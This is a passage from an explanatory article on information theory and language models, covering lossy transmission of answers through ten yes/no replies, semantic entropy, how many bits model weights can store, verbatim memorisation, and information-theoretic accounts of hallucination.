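The scheme fails if the two copies of Haiku produce different questions, which can happen for the same numerical reasons that arithmetic coding can fail. One fallback is to send the questions too. Rinberg and colleagues used PMATIC, the coarse-rounding method described earlier, to compress 90 transcripts to a total of 8,132 bytes, or about 720 bits per transcript instead of ten.

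### What ten bits can select

Rinberg and colleagues calculate the size of a full answer by counting almost 17 bits per token, as if all 100,277 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely at every step. Opus's solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, average 1,083 tokens. That is about 18,000 bits by this count, and ten bits are 0.06% of it.

The real information content is much lower, because most tokens are easy to predict. Arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B, an open language model, compressed Opus's AIME solutions to 7.3% of their nominal size. A solution of average length compresses to roughly 1,300 bits, and ten bits are 0.8% of that.

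Ten bits can select at most 2^10 = 1,024 texts for a given problem and a fixed copy of Haiku, however good the questions are. The 1,300 bits are an upper estimate of the uncertainty about Opus's wording, and a better model might lower the estimate considerably. But even 130 bits would correspond to about 2^130 equally likely texts, so the chance that Opus's solution is among the 1,024 would be practically zero.

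What may survive is whether the answer is correct.

### How many wrong answers became right

Rinberg and colleagues measured the recovery rate, the share of problems that Haiku first got wrong but solved after the questions. Rereading its own work might also help Haiku, so they ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. The control requires sending no bits, because the receiver can do this alone. The table gives averages over three trials for problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not.

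| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
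| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Together, these rates amount to about 118 recovered problems out of 557 with Opus's replies and 107 with Haiku's own. The ten bits themselves therefore added about 11 correct answers, or two percentage points. The largest gain was in geometry, at about five problems. The difference on AIME is only about one problem, which is too small to show that Opus's replies do harm.

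According to the paper's abstract, recovery on standard benchmarks was 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models. The 72% comes from the 12 number theory problems, on which Haiku recovered 67% without help. Some recoveries may also have come from trying again. When Haiku retried 39 AIME problems without any questions, it got 59% wrong, though it had previously got them all right.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Opus had the correct answer when it replied in these tests. According to the main text it did, but according to an appendix it worked from its own solution, which is all a real sender would have. In a separate test in which Opus was given the correct answer, the average recovery rate over the eight benchmarks, including problems that Opus had failed, was 26.6%, compared with 23.9% in the control. Two other versions withheld the correct answer, asked five questions at a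 time and let a judge model decide when to stop. The recovery rate was 22.0% in one, compared with 21.9% in its control, and 22.6% in the other, compared with 20.8%. These results suggest that the replies add roughly zero to two percentage points when the sender does not already have the correct answer.

The transcripts also support this. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered yes to every question, and Haiku corrected its answer anyway. In another 37%, Opus mostly confirmed what Haiku asked, but one or two replies exposed a misunderstanding. In one word problem, for example, Haiku had misread the phrase "10 times more than".

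Some of the replies in the published examples are wrong. In one example, Haiku's task is to total a shopping bill with a 10% tax on nonfood items. Its question is whether $5 of food and $11 of other goods, tax included, make $16. Opus's reply is no, although $16 is the correct total. Rinberg and colleagues describe this reply as revealing an arithmetic error, but Haiku had already included the correct total in its question, before it received any replies.

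An AIME example has the same problem. The task is to count the polynomials x³ + ax² + bx + c, with whole-number coefficients from −20 to 20, that take the same value at 2 and at exactly one other whole number. The constant c cancels out of this condition, so each suitable pair of a and b gives 41 polynomials. Haiku's questions include whether c can take all 41 values and whether to multiply by 41. Opus's answer to both is no, and the paper presents these replies as correcting a critical error. Both replies are wrong, since the correct answer, 738, is 18 × 41. Haiku reached the right result in both examples, but the replies can at most have prompted it to recheck its work.

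Increasing the number of questions from ten to 100 did not reliably help. Recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K but fell from 72.2% to 55.6% in number theory. Haiku's questions are often about the wrong things. When its program is wrong, they may be about type hints or unusual inputs instead of the actual mistake. Recovery on the Python problems rose to 51.5% when Opus also generated the questions. But a receiver that has only Haiku can't regenerate Opus's questions, so the sender would have to transmit them, which would take far more than ten bits.

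### Shorter rewrites and exact copies

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a less extreme lossy method. Opus solves a problem in full, then rewrites the solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. The sender compresses the rewrite using arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B. The table applies the reported percentages to an AIME solution of average length, so the sizes are approximate.

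| What the sender transmits | Size | What the receiver reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every token at almost 17 bits | 18,000 bits | Opus's solution |
| The solution, arithmetic-coded | 1,300 bits | Opus's solution |
| A short rewrite, arithmetic-coded | 700 bits | Opus's rewrite |
| The most compressible of ten rewrites | 610 bits | Opus's rewrite |
| Ten replies | 10 bits | A solution by Haiku |

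Rewriting roughly halves the compressed size, although it shortens the text by much more. In a typical example with Haiku as the writer, a solution shrank from 2,100 characters to 590, but each remaining character took almost twice as many bits. Phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore" are easy to predict, so they take up little space in the compressed file and removing them saves little.

Choosing the most compressible rewrite gave about 70% accuracy on AIME, the same as choosing one at random. To check that a rewrite kept more than the final answer, the researchers hid that answer before the model shortened the solution, then tested whether the model could work out the answer from the rewrite. They did not measure whether the rewrites were still clear or complete enough for a human reader.

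The paper's method for exact copies uses adapters, small sets of additional weights, trained for ten topics in a collection of chatbot conversations. The right adapter brings Mistral-7B's probabilities closer to the text and so reduces the KL divergence. This reduced the compressed size from 18% to 9% of the nominal size. Choosing the adapter automatically from the user's prompt gave 10%. One sentence in the paper gives about 3% for coding with adapters, but the tables show 9%, and the 3% figure matches the rewriting method. On Wikipedia text, adapters reduced the size only from 17.6% to 14.8%. These figures exclude the size of the adapters, which the receiver must already have.

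Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining the three methods. The sender would try the ten questions first, send a rewrite if the result is not good enough, and send an exact copy as a last resort. The sender would need a reliable way to tell whether the result is good enough. In their tests, a judge model without access to the correct answers gave Haiku's revised algebra solutions an average of 9.7 out of 10, but only 36% of them were right.

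### The entropy of meaning classes

Suppose the sender and receiver sort all possible texts into classes and agree to treat all texts in the same class as equivalent. Let M(X) be the class of the original text X. The distortion is 0 if the reconstruction X̂ is in the same class as X, and 1 otherwise.

With zero distortion, anyone who sees the reconstruction knows the class of the original. The reconstruction must therefore contain all the information about the class:

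I(X;X̂) ≥ I(M(X);X̂) = H(M(X)).

The first step is the data-processing inequality, which applies because the text determines its class. A decoder that returns one fixed text for each class achieves this minimum, so

R(0) = H(M(X)).

The entropy of the text splits into the entropy of its class and the remaining uncertainty about the wording:

H(X) = H(M(X)) + H(X|M(X)).

The second term is never negative, so the entropy of the classes is at most H(X). The two are equal only if the source never uses more than one wording for the same meaning.

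Here is a source that announces meetings in six possible ways.

| Message | Probability | Class | Code for the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The meeting is on Monday" | 1/4 | Monday | 0 |
| "We meet on Monday" | 1/4 | Monday | 0 |
| "The meeting is on Tuesday" | 1/8 | Tuesday | 10 |
| "We meet on Tuesday" | 1/8 | Tuesday | 10 |
| "The meeting is off" | 1/8 | Cancelled | 11 |
| "There is no meeting" | 1/8 | Cancelled | 11 |

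The entropy of the messages is 2.5 bits. The classes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their entropy is 1.5 bits, which the code in the last column achieves. The missing bit identifies which of two equally likely wordings was used.

Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, call the entropy of the classes "semantic entropy" and prove that it is the compression limit for long sequences of messages. *Semantic Huffman Coding using Synonymous Mapping* (2024) gives the same limit for variable-length codes. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) proves a similar result for data used only for tasks in which members of a class are interchangeable. Niu and Zhang's code preserves the class but not the exact words, so it is lossy for the text, although they describe their coding theorem as lossless. H(X) remains the bound for recovering the exact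 words.

The formula also gives a way to judge the ten replies. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so if solutions with the same final answer count as equal, there are only 1,000 classes. Their entropy is at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Opus could use its ten bits to send the answer itself, and Haiku could write a solution around it. This would give the right answer to all 34 problems in the table that Opus had solved, whereas the ten questions recovered two or three of them. Rinberg and colleagues make this point about GPQA, where two bits are enough to choose among four options.

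### Who decides that two texts mean the same

The entropy of the classes depends on how texts are grouped into them. Merging classes never raises it, and if all texts belong to one class, it is zero, because any text the decoder returns is acceptable. A claim that a compressor preserves meaning at a given number of bits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which texts count as having the same meaning. Niu and Zhang assume that the sender and receiver agree on this in advance, based on shared knowledge or the needs of the application.

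An early experiment with GPT-4 shows how hard it is to supply the rule for ordinary prose. In *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*, Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to compress excerpts from ten short stories and had a separate chat restore them. GPT-4 wrote a shorter version of each excerpt rather than supplying probabilities to a coder. To measure how much meaning survived, they turned the original and restored texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

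| Method | Reduction in size | Edit distance (0 = identical) | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, told to be lossless | 42.3% | 0.194 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4, told to preserve meaning | 77.2% | 0.556 | 0.936 |
| zlib, a conventional program | 46.9% | 0 | 1 |

When told to compress losslessly, GPT-4 still made errors and saved less space than zlib. When told to preserve meaning, it saved much more, and Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the technique could fit about five times as much text into a prompt. However, they measured size in bytes, while a model's input limit is measured in tokens. Unusual abbreviations may take more tokens than ordinary words of the same length.

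The similarity of 0.936 is also hard to interpret without the score for two unrelated stories. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say directly how the score relates to preserved meaning. Their example is the pair "Please send me an email on Monday" and "On Monday, send me an email, please", which should score highly. Replacing Monday with Tuesday in one of them would probably still give a high score, even though the day would be wrong.

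A similarity score does not define classes by itself, because two sentences can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. "Nearly all the patients recovered" is close to "most of the patients recovered", which is close to "many of the patients recovered", and a few more steps lead to "some of the patients recovered". If every close pair has to share a class, the first and last of these sentences end up in the same class.

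Researchers who estimate how uncertain a language model is face the same problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. Two answers usually go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that this test can separate answers with the same core meaning, for example when one adds a correct detail. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings.

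*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with those of a human rater. Two versions of the mutual-implication test and one embedding method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the standard procedure as comparing each new answer with the existing groups and starting another group if none fits. If the comparisons give inconsistent results, the order of the answers can change the groups and therefore the entropy.

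Computer programs allow a firmer rule because we can run them. Gilbert and colleagues had GPT-4 describe six Python functions, compress the descriptions and rebuild the functions from the compressed versions. Four were correct, and the other two had errors that also appeared when GPT-4 worked from the uncompressed descriptions. But the researchers relied on GPT-4 to judge whether the functions were equivalent. The MBPP benchmark instead runs each program on a set of tests, so sender and receiver can agree on which programs pass. Two programs that pass may still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover.

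## A language model's weights as a lossy store of its training data

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularised the idea that a chatbot is a lossy copy of its training data. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), he imagines someone who is about to lose Internet access forever and wants to keep all the text on the web, but has a server with only 1% of the space needed. A lossy program could store the statistical regularities of the text and answer questions with its gist. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT does much the same. On this view, its hallucinations (fluent but false answers) are compression errors like the wrong numbers in the Xerox scans, which people could find only by checking the original.

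Yet Delétang and colleagues used models of the same kind to compress text losslessly. This is compatible with Chiang's description because his server holds only the model, while a lossless decoder has both the model and a coded file.

### Weights with and without a coded file

A model's weights are its trained parameters. Suppose a sender wants to deliver the whole training set, x. The sender can transmit the weights, W, followed by the text, arithmetic-coded with the model's probabilities. The total length is

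size of W + log₂(1/p_W(x)) bits,

plus at most two bits for rounding. A receiver with both parts can recover every character. A receiver with only the weights can generate text that the model makes likely, but lacks the bits that would select the actual training text from everything else the model could produce.

Chiang mentions the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly. He says models like ChatGPT aren't eligible partly because they don't reconstruct the text exactly. Adding an arithmetic coder would solve that problem, but the model would still be far too big, because the prize counts the decompression program as part of the compressed size. The record when Chiang wrote was 115 megabytes, and Chinchilla's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes.

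### Coding the training set during training

The sender doesn't have to transmit the weights. Sender and receiver can start from identical untrained networks and train them on a file while coding it, as described earlier. When the file is the training set, each side runs the whole training process. This method is called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential".

The encoder codes each batch of text before training on it, and the decoder takes the same training step once it has recovered the batch. If p_(t−1) is the model after t − 1 batches and x_t is the next batch, the total length is

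L = Σ log₂(1/p_(t−1)(x_t)).

Each term is the model's loss, in bits, on a batch it has not yet trained on. The compressed size is therefore the area under the loss curve for the first pass over the data. Further passes do not add to this size, because the decoder already has the text.

A model small enough to follow by hand predicts an A with probability (number of As so far + 1)/(number of letters so far + 2), and a B with the remaining probability. For the text AAAAAAAB, the first A takes 1 bit to encode, the seventh takes only 0.19 bits, and the unexpected B takes 3.17. The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 bits for an untrained model. The final model gives A a probability of 80%. This would be the same wherever the B appeared, so a receiver who gets only the final model can't work out which of the eight possible orders was the original.

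With the final model's probabilities, the same text would take 4.58 bits. The other 1.6 bits were needed because the model was still learning the proportion of As as it encoded the text.

Ordinary training calculates the same losses but doesn't save the coded batches, so only the final weights remain.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the training data the weights can hold. They trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model encodes a sequence in only 300 bits, its weights must contain the other 404 bits of information about that sequence.

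In models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total information stored rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so most of those bits hold no retrievable data. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other experiments gave figures between 0.7 and 4 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, also used random tokens and compared training a whole model with training only an adapter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites results by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured the storage of random labels.

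| What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| Random tokens, whole model trained | 3.5 to 3.95 |
| Random tokens, adapter trained | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Made-up facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Made-up facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Made-up facts, weights reduced to 4 bits each | 0.7 |
| Random labels | 0.78 |

The random-token figures are lower limits, because a model might store more with better or longer training. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the total amount stored was still growing by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time.

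Even at the higher figures, a model's weights can hold only a tiny fraction of a modern training set. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits per token. LLaMA-7B needed 0.842 bits per character to code a new book, or about 3.4 bits per token at four characters per token. At that rate, the weights could hold roughly 0.06% of the bits needed to recover the training text. This estimate assumes that a capacity measured on models of at most 20 million parameters also applies to one 400 times as large.

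So this model has even less space relative to its training text than Chiang's server, which had 1% of the space needed. By this estimate, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold about 11% of the same text, though larger models usually train on more.

Facts take up space in a model's weights in a way that skills may not. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of museums. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. Across 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning has improved rapidly.

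### Text reproduced word for word

In a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and others, which Tan and colleagues cite, language models reproduced training examples word for word. Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quote would never succeed, because the model doesn't store the words themselves, is therefore too strong. A lossy store can hold some items exactly if it uses enough bits for them, just as a lossy scanner can reproduce most of the digits correctly.

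Which passages the weights store depends largely on repetition. At 3.4 bits per token, a passage of 50 tokens takes about 170 bits to store, however often it occurs in the training set. Storing it shortens the coded training set by about 170 bits if it occurs once and by about 1.7 million bits if it occurs 10,000 times, so storing a repeated passage reduces the training loss far more.

Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secret eight-digit numbers, each carrying 26.4 bits, in an adapter's training data. They trained the adapter for three passes and measured how many bits of each secret it had stored.

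| Copies in the training data | Average bits stored, out of 26.4 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

With 4.5 bits stored, a typical secret would still have a probability of only about one in 4 million. A user who asked for the secret would almost certainly get a different eight-digit number, with no sign that it was wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from rewards for its own answers, stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never produced one by chance.

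Morris and colleagues tested whether models could exactly reproduce the ordinary web text they were trained on. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token training sequence and checked whether the most likely continuation matched the rest. With very small training sets, it matched every time. As the training sets grew, the match rate fell until it was almost the same as for text the models had never seen. The remaining matches therefore came from predictable text, such as standard phrases, rather than memory of the particular sequence.

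That finding does not apply to passages that occur many times, because Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates. Real training sets contain many copies of famous speeches, licences and prayers.

Exact reproduction also doesn't require the model to have stored every bit. If the model assigns a probability of 90% to each token of a 32-token passage, always choosing the most likely token reproduces the passage perfectly, although encoding it would still take 4.9 bits. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would reproduce it only 3.4% of the time. A text can also leave a trace in the weights without being recoverable. In one case, Morris and colleagues could tell almost perfectly which texts a model had trained on, although it reproduced none of them.

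### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

If a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may never have been in its training data, or it may have been there but the weights may store too few bits about it. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) derives a lower limit on the error rate that separates these two causes.

Suppose there are N questions, each with K possible answers, and the right answers follow no pattern. The model sees the answers to M of the questions in training and can store B bits about them. It then has to answer a question drawn at random from all N. Its error rate, E, satisfies

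E ≥ (M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The right-hand term covers questions whose answers the model never saw. It can only guess these, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The left-hand term covers the answers it did see. Here δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate at r bits per fact, which comes from the rate-distortion function for K equally likely answers:

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1).

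The proof uses the data-processing inequality. The model's answers can't contain more than B bits about the facts in its training data, and an error rate of D on M facts requires at least M × R(D) bits.

If each question has ten possible answers, storing one fact exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. The table gives the limits for a memory of 160 bits and 5,000 questions. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

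| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on facts seen | Lowest error on all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the model is trained on more facts, it stores each one less accurately, but its overall error still falls. Storing 48 facts exactly and guessing the rest would give about 543 right answers. Spreading the same 160 bits over all 5,000 facts could give 845, for the same reason that good codes for coin flips do better than storing every second flip. As with those codes, the drawback is that errors can occur anywhere and are unmarked.

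Wang and colleagues then trained adapters to store made-up facts in existing language models. Each fact linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. An adapter's parameter count is proportional to its rank, so a rank-64 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as a rank-4 one. These are the error rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on facts it had seen in training.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
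| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The error rose as the number of facts increased, but with larger adapters it took more facts before the rise began. Three other models, with 30 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern at rank 16. For one of them, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the error on names it had never seen stayed close to 90%.

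The model had less to store when one fact determined several answers. On 8,192 questions, the error was 9.1% when each independent fact determined ten answers, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent.

The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show that the adapters had reached their storage capacity. Based on Qwen3-8B's dimensions, the rank-4 adapter has about 3.1 million parameters. The answers to all 28,672 questions amount to 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. The adapter changes only attention layers, which Tan and colleagues found to be an inefficient placement, but they still measured 0.53 bits per parameter with that placement in one case, on a smaller Qwen model.

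After allowing for lucky guesses, the rank-4 adapter recalled about 1,780 facts when Wang and colleagues trained it on either 2,048 or 8,192, but only about 510 when they trained it on 28,672. A full store also would not explain this drop, because the adapter could still have kept the 1,780. Interference between facts or too little training seems a likelier cause, since each fact appeared only 20 times. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for memory and do not claim that the errors match their formula.

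Some errors occur because a question's wording fails to retrieve information that is stored in the weights. With 512 facts, the DeepSeek-trained model got 3.5% of direct questions wrong but 15.2% of paraphrased ones.

### The cost of telling facts from non-facts

The formula assumes that the model needs no memory to identify which facts it has stored. In the 160-bit example, a list of which 48 of the 5,000 questions are covered would take nearly 390 bits, more than twice the memory available for the answers. Without such a list, the model can't reliably output "I don't know" for the other 4,952.

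*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much space an imperfect store of facts needs. Of a large number u of plausible statements, only n are facts, and no pattern shows which. The store has to accept the facts and reject everything else.

A counting argument gives the cost when the store rejects no facts. If it accepts a fraction q of the false statements, it accepts about qu statements in all. Each state of its memory therefore suits at most about (qu)ⁿ/n! possible sets of facts. There are about uⁿ/n! such sets, so the memory needs at least (1/q)ⁿ states, which is

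log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

A false-acceptance rate of 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.1% takes 10 bits. The store doesn't need to list any statement in full. A Bloom filter, a common data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, works similarly.

In the example with ten possible answers, recognising a stored fact at a 1% false-acceptance rate takes twice as many bits as storing the answer. Together they take about 10 bits per fact, so 160 bits would hold only 16 facts instead of 48. The store would also return answers to about 50 of the 4,984 questions whose facts it does not hold.

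Even a low rate of accepting false statements can let in a great many of them. In one experiment, Guo and Li used 10,000 random 13-digit numbers as facts. There are 10 trillion such numbers, so a 1% rate would mean accepting about 100 billion false ones. An exact list would exclude them all but take about 31 bits per fact, and the number of bits per fact rises without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

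Rejecting some facts as well makes the store cheaper. If it rejects a fraction a of the facts, the minimum is the KL divergence between its decisions on facts and on non-facts:

(1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/q) + a log₂(a/(1 − q)) bits per fact.

A store that rejects 10% of the facts and accepts 1% of the false statements needs 5.5 bits per fact. With the same memory and no rejected facts, it would accept 2.2% of the false statements. In this example, a model can therefore more than halve its false answers by refusing a tenth of the questions it could have answered correctly.

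Guo and Li prove that even when a store can assign graded confidence, the most memory-efficient one gives every fact the same high confidence, gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the false statements, and gives zero to the rest. This holds when logarithmic loss measures the store's errors, as it does in most language-model training. A confidence threshold therefore cannot remove the accepted false statements without also removing every fact.

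To test this, Guo and Li trained small networks to distinguish 15,145 random strings, which served as facts, from other random strings. The networks assigned high confidence to the facts, but also to a noticeable share of the false strings. When facts were given more weight in training, the networks recognised more of them but also accepted many more false strings. In one run, the measured divergence was 1.81 bits per fact, while the minimum for the same losses was 1.61. In theory, a store with 1.61 bits per fact would give a third of the false strings the same confidence as the facts.

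Guo and Li repeated the test with adapters on the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B, using either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum in all twelve runs. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. The false ISBNs, meaning those absent from the list, had realistic prefixes and valid check digits, so some may belong to real books.

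These networks learned from statements labelled as facts or non-facts, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from text without such labels and writes answers instead of judging statements. Guo and Li argue that any accept-or-reject rule built on a model's scores has the same trade-off, but no one knows how close a real chatbot comes to the optimum.

Chiang wondered whether a model could restate information in other words, the acceptable kind of blurriness, without fabricating anything. The theory allows this for a limited set of facts. Discarding the exact wording saves a lot of space, as the entropy of meaning classes showed, but the model still needs enough memory to store the facts and recognise which ones it has.

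### Guessing and test incentives

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination without appealing to any limit on a model's memory. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They argue that training would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no errors.

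Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is correct. A model can't reliably judge answers about patternless facts, such as birthdays, that were missing from its training data. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must still give some probability to dates it has no reason to prefer, and most of those dates are wrong. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the data indicates how many are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training.

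Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing always raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

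The accounts apply to different errors. Extra memory doesn't help with a fact absent from the training data, and in that case the right-hand term of the formula from Wang and colleagues agrees with Kalai's account. Kalai's account explains less about errors on facts that were present. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li (2025) that trained models on made-up personal profiles. A model with 253 million parameters answered correctly only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in the data, and one with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Although the facts were in their training data, both models produced well-formed false profiles instead of leaving gaps. A shortage of memory would explain this, but four appearances may also have been too few to learn from.

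Test incentives help explain why a model answers when it could decline. But if the model is equally confident in facts and some false statements, a penalty for wrong answers can only make it withhold both. More memory would reduce this overlap in confidence, as would retrieval, in which the model looks up the fact in an outside document.

Neither kind of account covers a model that repeats a false statement from its training data. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts anything the source of the documents can produce as a fact, and does not define truth separately. In Guo and Li's model, too, a fact is any statement on the list to be stored. Wang and colleagues also exclude outdated knowledge, conflicting evidence and errors caused by pressure to follow instructions. A model with unlimited memory and a perfect record of its training data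 could still make all these mistakes.
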